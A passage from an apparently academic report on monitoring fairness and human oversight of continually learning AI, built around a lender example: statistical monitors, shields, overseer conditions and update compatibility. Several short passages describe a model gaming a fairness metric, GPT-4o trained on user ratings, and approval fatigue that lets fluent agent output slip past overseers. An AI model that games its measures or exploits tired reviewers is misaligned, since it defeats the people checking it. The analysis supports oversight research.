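The margin above applies to a single check planned in advance. If the lender checked every week, using only that week's decisions, and each check had a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

Checking the accumulated data instead does not remove the problem. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a monitor that applies a fixed-confidence margin of this kind to a fair coin for ever will be wrong at some point with probability 1. At 95% confidence, the proof applies only after e⁴⁰ tosses, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, but the chance of at least one error starts rising with the second check.

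The remedy is a wider margin. For a fixed number of checks, the lender can divide the 5% among them. For a monitor that checks after every decision and never stops, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give a margin that holds at all times together:

ε = √( 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln n / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / n )

With 4,000 decisions per group, this gives a gap of 12 points, plus or minus 9.6, which no longer proves a breach. The table shows how many decisions the lender needs if the observed rates stay at 62% and 50%.

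| When the lender checks | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|
| Once | About 1,500 |
| Every week for a year | About 3,100 |
| After every decision, indefinitely | About 7,700 |

Weekly checks are probably the best choice here, because the model changes only once a week.

These figures all assume that the true approval rates stay the same while the data are collected. If 200 people from each group apply every week, collecting 1,500 decisions per group takes seven and a half weeks, and the measured gap is an average across eight versions of the model. If the lender restarts the count each Monday, the margin on the gap is about 19 points, and the lender can only prove a breach when the observed gap exceeds 24 points.

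No monitor can avoid this problem entirely. The lender can always count its past approvals, but Cano and colleagues show that estimating long-run fairness requires some assumption about how the system changes. Their counterexample is a coin that always lands tails until some unknown moment and heads from then on. An observer who has seen only tails can't know whether the switch is still to come.

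The lender can avoid much of the wait by keeping several thousand old applications from each group and scoring them with the new weights every Sunday night. This tests the new model before the lender uses it to make decisions, although it will miss a fault that affects only new kinds of applicant.

### Following a gap that moves

In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) built a monitor for a quantity that changes as the system runs. They assume that the amount by which each event shifts the average is known, but the average's starting value is not.

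They explain the method with a coin whose chance of heads goes up by a fixed amount after each head and down by the same amount after each tail. Let xₛ be 1 if toss s is a head and 0 if it is a tail, and let Dₛ be the total shift before that toss. The estimate of the chance of heads at toss t is

p̂ₜ = (1/t) × Σ (xₛ − Dₛ) + Dₜ

The monitor subtracts the known shift from each result and averages the corrected results to estimate the starting value, then adds back the total shift so far to estimate the current value. For example, suppose the value rises by 0.01 between tosses, heads count as 1 and tails as 0, and the results are head, head, tail. The corrected results are 1, 0.99 and −0.02. Their average is 0.657, and adding back 0.02 gives 0.677. Three tosses are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same correction works over thousands.

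In the lending example, a borrower's credit score rises by one point after a repaid loan and falls by one after a default. Each repayment or default therefore moves the average score of a group of N people by 1/N. The monitor estimates the difference between two groups' average scores, so it measures how lending has affected them over time, whereas approval rates only describe the lender's decisions.

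The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated bank with two lending policies. One policy only maximised the bank's reward. The other also tried to provide *equal opportunity*, meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. The monitor's estimates matched the true gap throughout, and each update took about 3 microseconds. In the long run, the policy designed to be fair left a more unequal distribution of credit scores than the one that ignored fairness. One explanation is that the policy designed to be fair can grant more loans to people who then default, which lowers their scores. Earlier simulations had found the same effect, so the monitor did not cause it.

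The assumption about shifts is the weak point, because a real credit score also changes when someone misses a phone bill or borrows elsewhere. The monitor adds up every shift, so small mistakes can accumulate. Its guarantee also applies to each moment separately, so it doesn't cover the higher chance of error that comes from checking repeatedly.

A monitor can need even more observations when information is missing. Henzinger and colleagues (2025) monitored a simulated lender whose applicants' credit scores were hidden from the monitor. Reducing the margin of error on the gap in approval rates to 10 percentage points would have taken about 10¹² observations. At a thousand observations a day, that is nearly three million years, so the mathematical guarantee was correct but useless in practice. The number was so large mainly because of a very cautious assumption about how long the process takes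 to stop depending on its starting point, and better assumptions would reduce it.

### Shields that change decisions

A monitor of this kind only gives a warning, but a *fairness shield* sits between the model and the applicant and can overrule the model. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents shields that keep the gap within a limit at the end of a set number of decisions while overruling the model as little as possible.

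For a limit on approval rates, the shield needs only four running totals: the applicants and the approvals in each group. Before use, a program works backwards from the last decision. If the final totals are within the limit, the remaining cost is 0, and if they are not, it is infinite. For any earlier totals, the expected cost v is

v(totals) = Σ θ(x) × min{ v(totals if the shield follows the model), c + v(totals if it overrules the model) }

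Here θ(x) is the probability that the next case is x, where x includes the applicant's group and the model's recommendation, and c is the cost of overruling that recommendation. In use, the shield looks up both options and chooses the one with the lower cost.

Suppose the gap in approval rates between two groups may not exceed 10 percentage points over 100 decisions. After 99 decisions, the lender has approved 30 of 50 majority applicants and 24 of 49 minority applicants. If the last applicant is from the minority, refusal would leave rates of 60% and 48%, a gap of 12 points, so the shield must approve, whatever the model recommends. If the last applicant is from the majority, approval would leave a gap of almost 12 points, so the shield must refuse. The lender stays within the limit in both cases, but the last applicant's loan depends on the previous 99 decisions.

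The researchers tested shields on four well-known datasets, including one on German credit applicants, with limits from 5 to 20 points. The models never broke the limit with a shield, but without one they broke it in 44% of cases for approval rates and 65% for equal opportunity.

These figures overstate how biased the models were, because each approval-rate test covered only 100 decisions. If an unbiased model approves half of all applicants, and each group has 50 applicants, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points about 27% of the time. Because a shield enforces equal results over a short period, it sometimes overrules an unbiased model.

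The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the fairness measure. With a limit of 10 points, the shields for approval rates reduced accuracy by less than 9% in every setting. For equal opportunity, the loss was above 8% in six of seven settings and above 50% in two, although the paper describes the loss as small in most cases.

Shields suit systems that learn because they count actual decisions, so their guarantee at the end of the period does not depend on correctly predicting what the model will recommend. If retraining changes the model, the shield may overrule it more often than necessary, but the gap will still end up within the limit. Keeping the gap within the limit over successive periods is harder. In tests with ten periods of 50 decisions, shields recalculated for each period always stayed within the limit, while one simpler design did so in only 56% of equal-opportunity runs.

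A shield can hide a fault in the model, because the lender's final approval rates would look fine even as the model's recommendations got steadily worse. The lender should therefore monitor the recommendations too, and treat a rise in the number of overruled decisions as a trigger in its own right.

### Rules that filter actions

Some principles concern single actions, such as never sending a refusal without a reason. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues proposed a *normative supervisor* for these in 2021. It works with an agent that has learned the value of each possible action through reinforcement learning. Before the agent acts, the supervisor translates the situation and the rules into logical statements, and a theorem prover works out which actions the rules forbid. The agent then chooses the action with the highest learned value from those that remain.

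The rules are written in *defeasible deontic logic*. "Deontic" means the logic deals with duties and permissions, and "defeasible" means its rules can have exceptions. For example, a lender could forbid the use of postcodes in general but allow it for checking flood risk. People can also change the rules without retraining the agent. This suits a system that keeps learning, because new experience may change which permitted action the agent prefers but not which actions are forbidden.

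The researchers tested the idea on Pac-Man, a video game in which the player can earn points by eating ghosts. "Vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghosts, and "vegetarian" Pac-Man must not eat the blue one. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) repeated these tests with a different logical system, using an agent trained on 250 games and evaluated on 1,000. Forbidding the act of eating was not enough, because a ghost could run into Pac-Man while he stood still. A further rule forbade him from stopping where this might happen, but he could still sometimes eat a ghost because the supervisor controls his moves and the outcome also depends on the ghosts.

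A more abstract duty takes more steps to turn into something measurable. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) required Pac-Man to be "benevolent", so the rules had to state that eating a person is not benevolent, and then specify what counts as eating the ghost. The lender's principle also had to be turned into a measurable property, but this game has only one ghost and a handful of moves.

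Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. Neufeld and colleagues designed their approach to handle such cases, as well as apparent conflicts between rules. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) later found that these techniques still could not accommodate some sets of rules, and proposed adding a count of violations.

In the lender's case, a supervisor could block a refusal letter that gives no reason. It would not detect the gap in approval rates, because each refusal may be permissible on its own. It also cannot apply a rule against refusing someone "because of ethnicity" unless another program can tell when that has happened.

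### Why most alarms may be false

That other program is usually an imperfect detector. Suppose a company uses one to check its chatbot's conversations and flag those in which the chatbot manipulates a customer. One conversation in 10,000 contains a breach. The detector catches 99% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations.

If a million conversations contain 100 breaches, a detector that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations will raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms will be correct, or about 1 in 100. Even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than there are breaches, because harmless conversations are so much more common.

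If a single alarm disabled the chatbot, a company with 1,000 conversations a day would have its chatbot disabled about ten times a day, even though a real breach would occur only once every ten days. Staff would soon ignore the alarms or remove the trigger.

A second detector with the same error rates could check every flagged conversation. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two detectors built on similar language models will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

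The daily number of alarms is more informative than any single alarm. In normal use, the company sees about ten a day. If the chatbot learns a bad habit and 1 conversation in 100 becomes a breach, the number rises to about 20 a day. The company could send individual alarms to a person for review and stop the learning when the daily count stays well above normal. This approach would not catch a rare but terrible breach, such as encouraging a suicide. Such a breach calls for an immediate response to a single case, which requires a much more accurate detector.

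### Fair by one measure and unfair by another

So far the lender has measured fairness by the gap in approval rates, but other measures can give a different result for the same decisions. Suppose 70% of majority applicants and 50% of minority applicants would repay a loan, and the model makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
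| Would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Would repay, and approved | 560 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Would default, but approved | 60 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Approval rate | 62% | 50% |
| Share of approved who repay | 90% | 80% |

The approval rates are the same as before, and by that measure the model is in breach. By equal opportunity it is fair, because 80% of those who would repay get a loan in each group. A third measure compares default rates among approved applicants, and by that one the model is unfair, because approved members of the minority default twice as often.

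Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and Alexandra Chouldechova proved a closely related result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Chouldechova's argument rests on one equation. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, T the share of those people whom the model approves, F the share of defaulters whom it approves, and V the share of approved applicants who repay. Then

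F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

For the minority, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the table. If V and T are the same in both groups but p differs because the groups repay at different rates, F must differ too, unless the model makes no mistakes of this kind.

This is a serious objection to any trigger that refers only to "fairness", because a lawyer could find one measure that the lender fails and another that it meets. The objection is weaker against a trigger that names its measure, but choosing that measure is a moral decision about which unfairness matters most, and someone has to defend it openly.

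The lender also has repayment records only for the people it approved, so it cannot calculate equal opportunity without assumptions about the other applicants. It can calculate approval rates without such assumptions, which is a practical reason to start with them.

### Who sets the limit, and what it misses

Statistics can show whether the gap exceeds 5 points, but not why the limit should be 5 rather than 2 or 10. The lender benefits from a generous limit, and it can always pass if it chooses the limit after seeing the results. An outside body could set the limit in advance and run the monitor itself. Henzinger and colleagues suggest independent watchdogs of this kind, since running their monitor doesn't require knowing how the lender's model works. It does require the lender's data, so someone must have the power to demand them.

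A learning system may also score well on a measure while breaching the principle behind it. If the lender rewards its model for a small gap in approval rates, the model could close the gap by approving minority applicants who are likely to default and would be left worse off by the debt. It could also approve minority applicants for much smaller loans, which a count of approvals would not detect. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, where it used user ratings both to train the model and to test it. The usual precaution is to keep at least one measure out of training and have people examine a sample of cases by hand. This makes gaming less likely but can't rule it out, because a shortcut that improves the score on one measure may also improve it on the other.

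Breaches are hardest to detect when nobody knows how to measure the principle involved. A debt-collection chatbot could humiliate people without using a forbidden word, and no formula for dignity would reliably detect it. Corrêa and Mönig require human moderation in high-risk uses because ethical questions have no easy yes-or-no answers and the context changes over time.

A trigger can rely on human judgment instead of a calculation. The company could stop the chatbot's learning after three upheld complaints of degrading treatment in a month, or as soon as a trained employee reports a serious case. Such a rule might have made OpenAI act on its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

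Complaints can reveal that a chatbot has insulted someone, but they are a poor way to detect a 12-point gap in approval rates, because a refused borrower can't see how the lender treated everyone else. Groups can also organise false complaints, much as Tay's users organised their messages, so someone has to investigate complaints before they count. The lender therefore needs both triggers, using statistics to detect patterns that no individual can see and human reports to detect wrongs that nobody has defined in advance.

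## What a human overseer needs when the system keeps changing

A monitor can establish that the lender's approval gap has passed 5 points, but the *overseer* still has to decide whether to stop the retraining, withdraw the model or wait for more evidence. The overseer is the person an organisation assigns to watch a system in use, with the power to override or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight is a deliberate activity and doesn't happen just because employees are present while the system runs.

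A system that learns in use is harder to oversee because an overseer relies heavily on experience. Over several months she finds out where the system tends to go wrong, and one update can make much of that knowledge useless.

### Oversight and control

Parliament's draft used "oversight" for everything from watching a system to halting it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight. *Control* is what people do before or during operation to prevent a failure. *Oversight* is reviewing what a system has already done, or setting policy for it, to find failures, repair the damage and make the next failure less likely. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. For example, an alarm about the approval gap helps future applicants only if someone can then stop the model.

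Control and oversight differ mainly in timing. An employee exercises control if she checks the lender's new weights on Sunday night and can reject them, but oversight if she checks them on Monday afternoon, when the model has already refused people. Manheim and Homewood concede that the distinction also depends on where one draws the system's boundaries. A factory with a quality inspector could be an automated line under oversight, or a single larger system with a control inside it. They ask organisations to state which they mean and how the arrangement is supposed to work.

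They also point out that control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge each case as it arises. According to control theory, engineers can control a system only if they know how it behaves and get enough feedback from it. The lender's model behaves slightly differently every week, so engineers have to keep updating that knowledge.

Most overseers do some of both, and what they can notice depends on their position.

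| Position | At the lender | What this person sees of a fault that starts in week 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | A loan officer who signs every decision | Single refusals, each of which may look reasonable |
| Watches and can intervene | A risk manager with weekly totals and a stop control | A widening gap, after some weeks |
| Decides whether to use the system | A director | Whatever the others report |

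Gaube and colleagues argue that high-risk uses need several layers of oversight, with information passing between them. An officer who keeps seeing odd refusals should be able to alert the risk manager, who has the totals. But adding people does not automatically make oversight safer. In a hiring system they worked through, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

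### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she has:

- *causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would help;
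- *self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

They treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. So if the lender gives an employee the title of overseer but tells her nothing about the updates, she is not morally responsible for harm she had no way to recognise, though the managers who designed her job may well be.

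Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because the answer differs between, say, a factory robot and a university admissions tool. The conditions are therefore better for identifying what an overseer lacks than for certifying that she is good enough. They were not written with learning systems in mind, but learning affects all four.

An overseer's causal power can be illusory. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A switch that stops only the Sunday retraining is almost a pseudo-option, because the faulty weights stay in use. Overriding a single refusal helps that applicant and leaves the current model unchanged, but it also creates a training example. If the applicant repays, the next retraining moves the model slightly towards the overseer's view, and if he defaults, it moves the model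 away. Her override therefore influences future decisions, possibly without her knowing it.

Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving cars and whose mind wanders because nothing happens. Reliability makes this worse, since it is rational to watch a system less when it rarely fails. An overseer who had watched the 60 uneventful rounds before the refund agent's collapse would have been ill prepared to notice it.

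An overseer is less likely to have fitting intentions when she benefits from the fault. Suppose the lender pays its risk manager a bonus for low default rates, and the model lowers them by refusing more applicants from the minority. Her bonus may then grow as the discrimination gets worse. Accountability can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding.

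The greatest damage is to epistemic access, because an update changes the very thing the overseer has learned about.

### When an update makes experience out of date

Suppose a loan officer can check 200 of every 1,000 applications by hand. She has learned that the model is bad at judging self-employed people, whose income varies, so she checks all 200 of them, corrects every error in those cases, and accepts the model's other recommendations. Then the lender installs a more accurate model.

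| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 200 self-employed applicants | 80 | 10 |
| Errors on 800 other applicants | 20 | 50 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 90% | 94% |
| Errors left after the officer's checks | 20 | 50 |
| Accuracy of model and officer together | 98% | 95% |

The model has improved by 4 points, but the lender's decisions have got worse by 3. The officer is as careful as before, but she is checking the wrong people. If someone told her that 45 of the 60 errors now concern people who recently changed jobs, she could check those applicants instead, provided there are no more than 200. Only 15 errors would remain, and the joint accuracy would be 98.5%.

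These figures are invented, but Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that the effect is real. They built a platform called CAJA, on which a person and an AI work together in an abstract game. Because nobody has played the game before, differences in skill matter little, and the results depend mainly on how well each player has learned when to trust the AI. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the work, they report that an update that made the AI more accurate could lower the team's performance.

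They also found in three high-stakes prediction tasks that standard training methods do not produce *compatible* updates, meaning updates that preserve what users have learned about when to trust the system. Standard methods minimise total error, whether or not the errors are new.

An abstract game probably exaggerates how much people depend on the AI's track record, since a loan officer also knows something about loans. But she is worse off than a player because she finds out whether an approval was right only when the borrower repays or defaults. That can take months, and by then the lender has changed the weights a dozen times, so she may never learn how reliable the current version is.

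#### A penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues proposed changing the training objective so that an error costs more if the old model got the same case right. In simplified form:

total loss = loss on all cases + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

The number λ sets how much compatibility matters. Suppose the lender can choose between two new models. Model A is the one in the table, with 60 errors, 45 of them new. Model B makes 70 errors, but only 5 are new. If each error counts as 1, ordinary training prefers A, by 60 to 70. With λ = 0.5, the totals are

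- A: 60 + 0.5 × 45 = 82.5
- B: 70 + 0.5 × 5 = 72.5

and training prefers B. If 55 of B's errors concern self-employed applicants, the officer will catch them out of habit, and only 15 will remain. The lender gives up one point of accuracy in the model and gains 3.5 points in its actual decisions.

Bansal and colleagues found that the penalty made updates more compatible and kept accuracy high. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended this work by tailoring the penalty to each user, since two officers may have learned to trust the model on different kinds of cases. The gains varied widely between users.

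The penalty discourages new errors but gives no extra reason to remove old ones, so a group that the old model treated unfairly may go on getting bad recommendations. The lender should also compare each new model with the version its officers last learned to work with, as well as with last week's, because small losses add up. If each weekly update spoils only 2% of the answers that were right the week before, and no later update repairs them, then after twelve weeks 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of January's correct answers are wrong, although each update looked compatible.

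#### Compatible updates of language models

When an updated language model gets a case wrong that the old version got right, researchers call it a *negative flip*. *MUSCLE* (2024) found flip rates above 60% in some combinations of update and task. The rates were high for summaries, where even a slight fall in the score can count as a flip. Flips were more common when the new model was only a little better than the old one, as is usual with frequent small updates. *MUSCLE* proposes an adapter, a small trainable addition to the model, which reduced flips and mostly kept the gains in performance.

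Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied whether it is possible to predict which correct answers a model will get wrong after an update. They compared successive versions of open models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Across five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. Yet on one programming test, each new version failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved, out of the 43 to 125 such problems that the researchers kept for analysis.

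No single warning sign worked everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was the new model's low confidence in its answer. On one large test, it ranked a flipped answer as riskier than an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time among questions the old model had answered correctly. In ordinary use nobody knows which questions those are, and without that knowledge the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

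Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. All the models in the five main comparisons had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest dates from April 2025, so today's much larger models may flip more or less often. Still, the study gives little reason to think a lender could just give its overseer a list of cases to recheck.

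Other work limits the flips during training. *FlipGuard* (2024) does this when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model a new ability, declining to answer unanswerable questions about images, and sets a threshold for declining that limits how many correct answers are lost.

A low flip rate is useful, but an overseer also needs to know where the flips are. She can easily catch fifty new errors if she knows they are all among people who recently changed jobs, but not if they are scattered at random, even though the flip rate is the same.

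### How well people oversee AI in practice

All this assumes that a well-informed overseer does her job, and the evidence for that is not encouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

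Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can evade a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the seven documents precisely defines "meaningful" oversight.

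He concludes that such policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shift blame to front-line staff. He would instead make an agency justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

Green defines oversight as human judgment at the moment of a particular decision, so his findings count heavily against relying on the loan officer, but much less against relying on a risk manager who studies weekly totals. But he also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, in the United States, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His remedy would need adapting for a system that learns, because approval in January would cover only January's weights. The public would also have to approve the retraining procedure and the limits on what it may change.

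#### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested oversight on 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, was led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of twelve pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

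The researchers gave 474 of the professionals advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Another 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The remaining 460 had no AI. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. They followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still affected whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

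In interviews with 13 of the participants, the researchers heard that professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. In its summary of the project, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

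That conclusion seems right for this kind of oversight, though most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time, whichever one they had. This gave them the sort of conflict of interest that Sterz and colleagues warn about. They also had two advantages that the lender's overseer may lack: they could see how much weight the AI gave to gender, and the AI stayed the same for all twelve choices.

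#### Overseers who wear out

Twelve choices are also too few for boredom to set in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight requires. When an agent asks permission at every step, users develop "approval fatigue" and begin to approve requests without reading them. Over a longer period, they also lose practice at the underlying work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case when she must take over.

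Mitchell and colleagues describe a further danger in systems that learn from feedback. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the agent will produce more output of this kind, and its plans will become harder to examine properly. Mitchell and colleagues infer this from other people's findings and did not measure the feedback loop itself, but it is plausible because training on users' ratings had a similar effect on GPT-4o. In a system that retrains weekly, a month of careless approvals could start to affect the weights before the month ends.

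Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies, including breaks, rotation between tasks, and having the overseer write down her own judgment before she sees the AI's. Planting known errors and counting how many she catches may be the most informative. If she finds 12 out of 20, the lender knows it cannot treat her signature as proof that a decision is correct. If the system learns in use, the lender must also keep the planted errors out of the training data, or the model will learn from them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring overseers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results against them.

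### Reviewing loans or reviewing updates

The lender can ask people to check each decision or each change in the model, and the two take very different amounts of work. If 400 people apply each week and each application takes 10 minutes to review properly, reviewing them all takes about 67 hours a week, or nearly two full-time jobs.

Suppose an employee reviews the weekly update instead. A program scores several thousand saved applications with both the old and new weights and lists those whose outcome has changed. She spends 30 minutes reading the summary, 400 minutes examining 40 of the changed cases and 60 minutes deciding what to do. The review takes her 490 minutes, or about 8 hours.

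| What people review | Reviews per week | Minutes each | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 400 | 10 | 67 |
| One weekly update | 1 | 490 | 8 |
| One update after every decision | 400 | 490 | 3,267 |

Reviewing an update takes 490 minutes and reviewing a decision takes 10, so reviewing updates takes less work whenever one update covers more than 49 decisions. The advantage grows with the number of applications. At 4,000 a week, reviewing them all would take 667 hours, while reviewing the update would still take about 8. But the advantage disappears if the system changes constantly. An agent that writes a note to its memory after every task makes one update per task, so nobody could give each note a full review. The owner would have to collect the notes and have someone review them in batches.

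Reviewing updates is also better for finding the fault in the lender's model, because a shift against certain postcodes shows up in a list of changed cases. But it does not help applicants with unusual circumstances. HIIG, a German research institute that studied oversight in credit lending, considers human judgment essential in ambiguous cases. If one application in ten is ambiguous, reviewing those 40 by hand adds about 7 hours. The lender could then review both the updates and the ambiguous applications in 15 hours a week, less than a quarter of the time it would take to review every application.

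### What the overseer should have

*A change log that she can read.* A list of altered weights would tell her nothing. She needs to know what the change does to applicants, for example:

> In week 9, the outcome changed for 212 of 8,000 saved applications: 90 refusals became approvals and 122 approvals became refusals. Of the 122 new refusals, 74 come from three postcodes. The approval gap rose from 4.8 to 6.1 points.

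With this entry, an overseer could have questioned the postcodes in week 9, when the fault began, instead of week 14.

*Notice of what changed.* A log does little for an overseer who opens it once a quarter, so the lender should tell everyone who relies on the model about an update before it takes effect, and point out the kinds of case where their experience no longer applies. The loan officer in the earlier example needed only one sentence about people who had recently changed jobs. After a large change, the lender should also test whether its overseers can still spot errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) leaves open how often to repeat such tests, because they are expensive. Weekly tests would be impractical, but the lender can use the log to decide when a new one is worth the cost.

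The lender needs two working controls, one that stops the learning and one that takes the model out of use, and the overseer must know which is which. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a stop button or something similar, but as Langer and colleagues point out, an auditor with a checklist might only confirm that there is one. The lender should test both controls in a drill, with real staff taking over the applications, and repeat the drill when the surrounding software changes.

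The overseer needs the authority to stop the model on her own judgment. If she must first persuade the head of sales, she has no causal power in the sense of Sterz and colleagues. The lender should put this authority in writing and should not punish her for a false alarm. Her pay should not depend on the number of loans or on the default rate.

The overseer needs time to act. At present the new weights go into use the morning after the retraining, which leaves no time for an 8-hour review. Retraining on Thursday night would leave all of Friday for the review, though the data would be slightly older. Some systems, such as Tay, are too fast for any schedule like this. For these, people have to choose in advance what will trigger a shutdown and let a program stop the system. The overseer can then take her time deciding whether to switch it back on.

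## Whether to freeze a system or approve each update

After an overseer stops the lender's Sunday retraining, someone has to decide whether the model may learn again. The lender can freeze the model permanently and run it as a locked system, or it can use *update approval*, letting the model keep learning but testing each update and accepting or rejecting it before it takes effect. Parliament's draft left this choice open.

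### The argument for disabling the learning

The case for freezing a model after a serious breach has four premises:

1. The lender may use its model only because it has evidence that one particular version is acceptable.
2. Learning replaces that version with one that the evidence does not cover.
3. After a serious breach, it is unacceptable to run a version without such evidence.
4. The earlier version is still safe.

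If all four premises are true, the lender should stop the retraining and restore the version it tested in January. The argument is attractive because the lender doesn't have to find out what went wrong before acting. But there is a reasonable objection to each premise.

Evidence can cover many versions of a system at once. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) presents a method for finding a region of weights in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy. The region can be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Suppose someone proves that the lender's model stays accurate enough as long as the weight on "same job for two years" is between 0.3 and 0.6, and every other weight is within similar limits. An update that moves this weight from 0.5 to 0.42 then needs no new accuracy test, because the proof already covers the result.

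Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, prove something similar for an AI that analyses data by choosing from a fixed list of statistical methods. They count an error whenever at least one method on the list would give a false positive. If these errors are rare, false positives will be rare whichever method the AI picks, so its owner can replace the language model without testing it again.

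These proofs cover only the requirements that someone wrote down. A proof about accuracy would not have stopped the lender's model from learning to give applicants from certain postcodes lower scores. If a serious breach happens within the proven limits, the limits must have left something out, so this objection is weakest after such a breach, when the lender needs it.

The evidence about the old version may also cover most of what a new version does. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that two versions of a model usually agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases, and that they make the same mistakes in those cases. If an update changes the outcome for 2% of applications, accuracy can fall by at most 2 percentage points. But twelve such updates could change up to 24% of outcomes. The changes could also be concentrated in one group. If an ethnic minority makes up 6% of applicants,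 an update that changes 2% of all decisions could affect a third of that minority.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of case an update should affect. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on how often decisions have changed in other cases. For example, an update meant to improve decisions about self-employed people should leave almost all decisions about other people unchanged.

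The other two premises depend on how well a frozen model performs. If it gets worse with age, stopping the learning also harms people, and the lender cannot assume that January's version is still safe. The fault may also have been there from the start. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues trained three standard models to predict students' grades, and all three underestimated women's grades from their first training. Restoring an earlier version would not help if that version has the same bias.

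### What freezing costs

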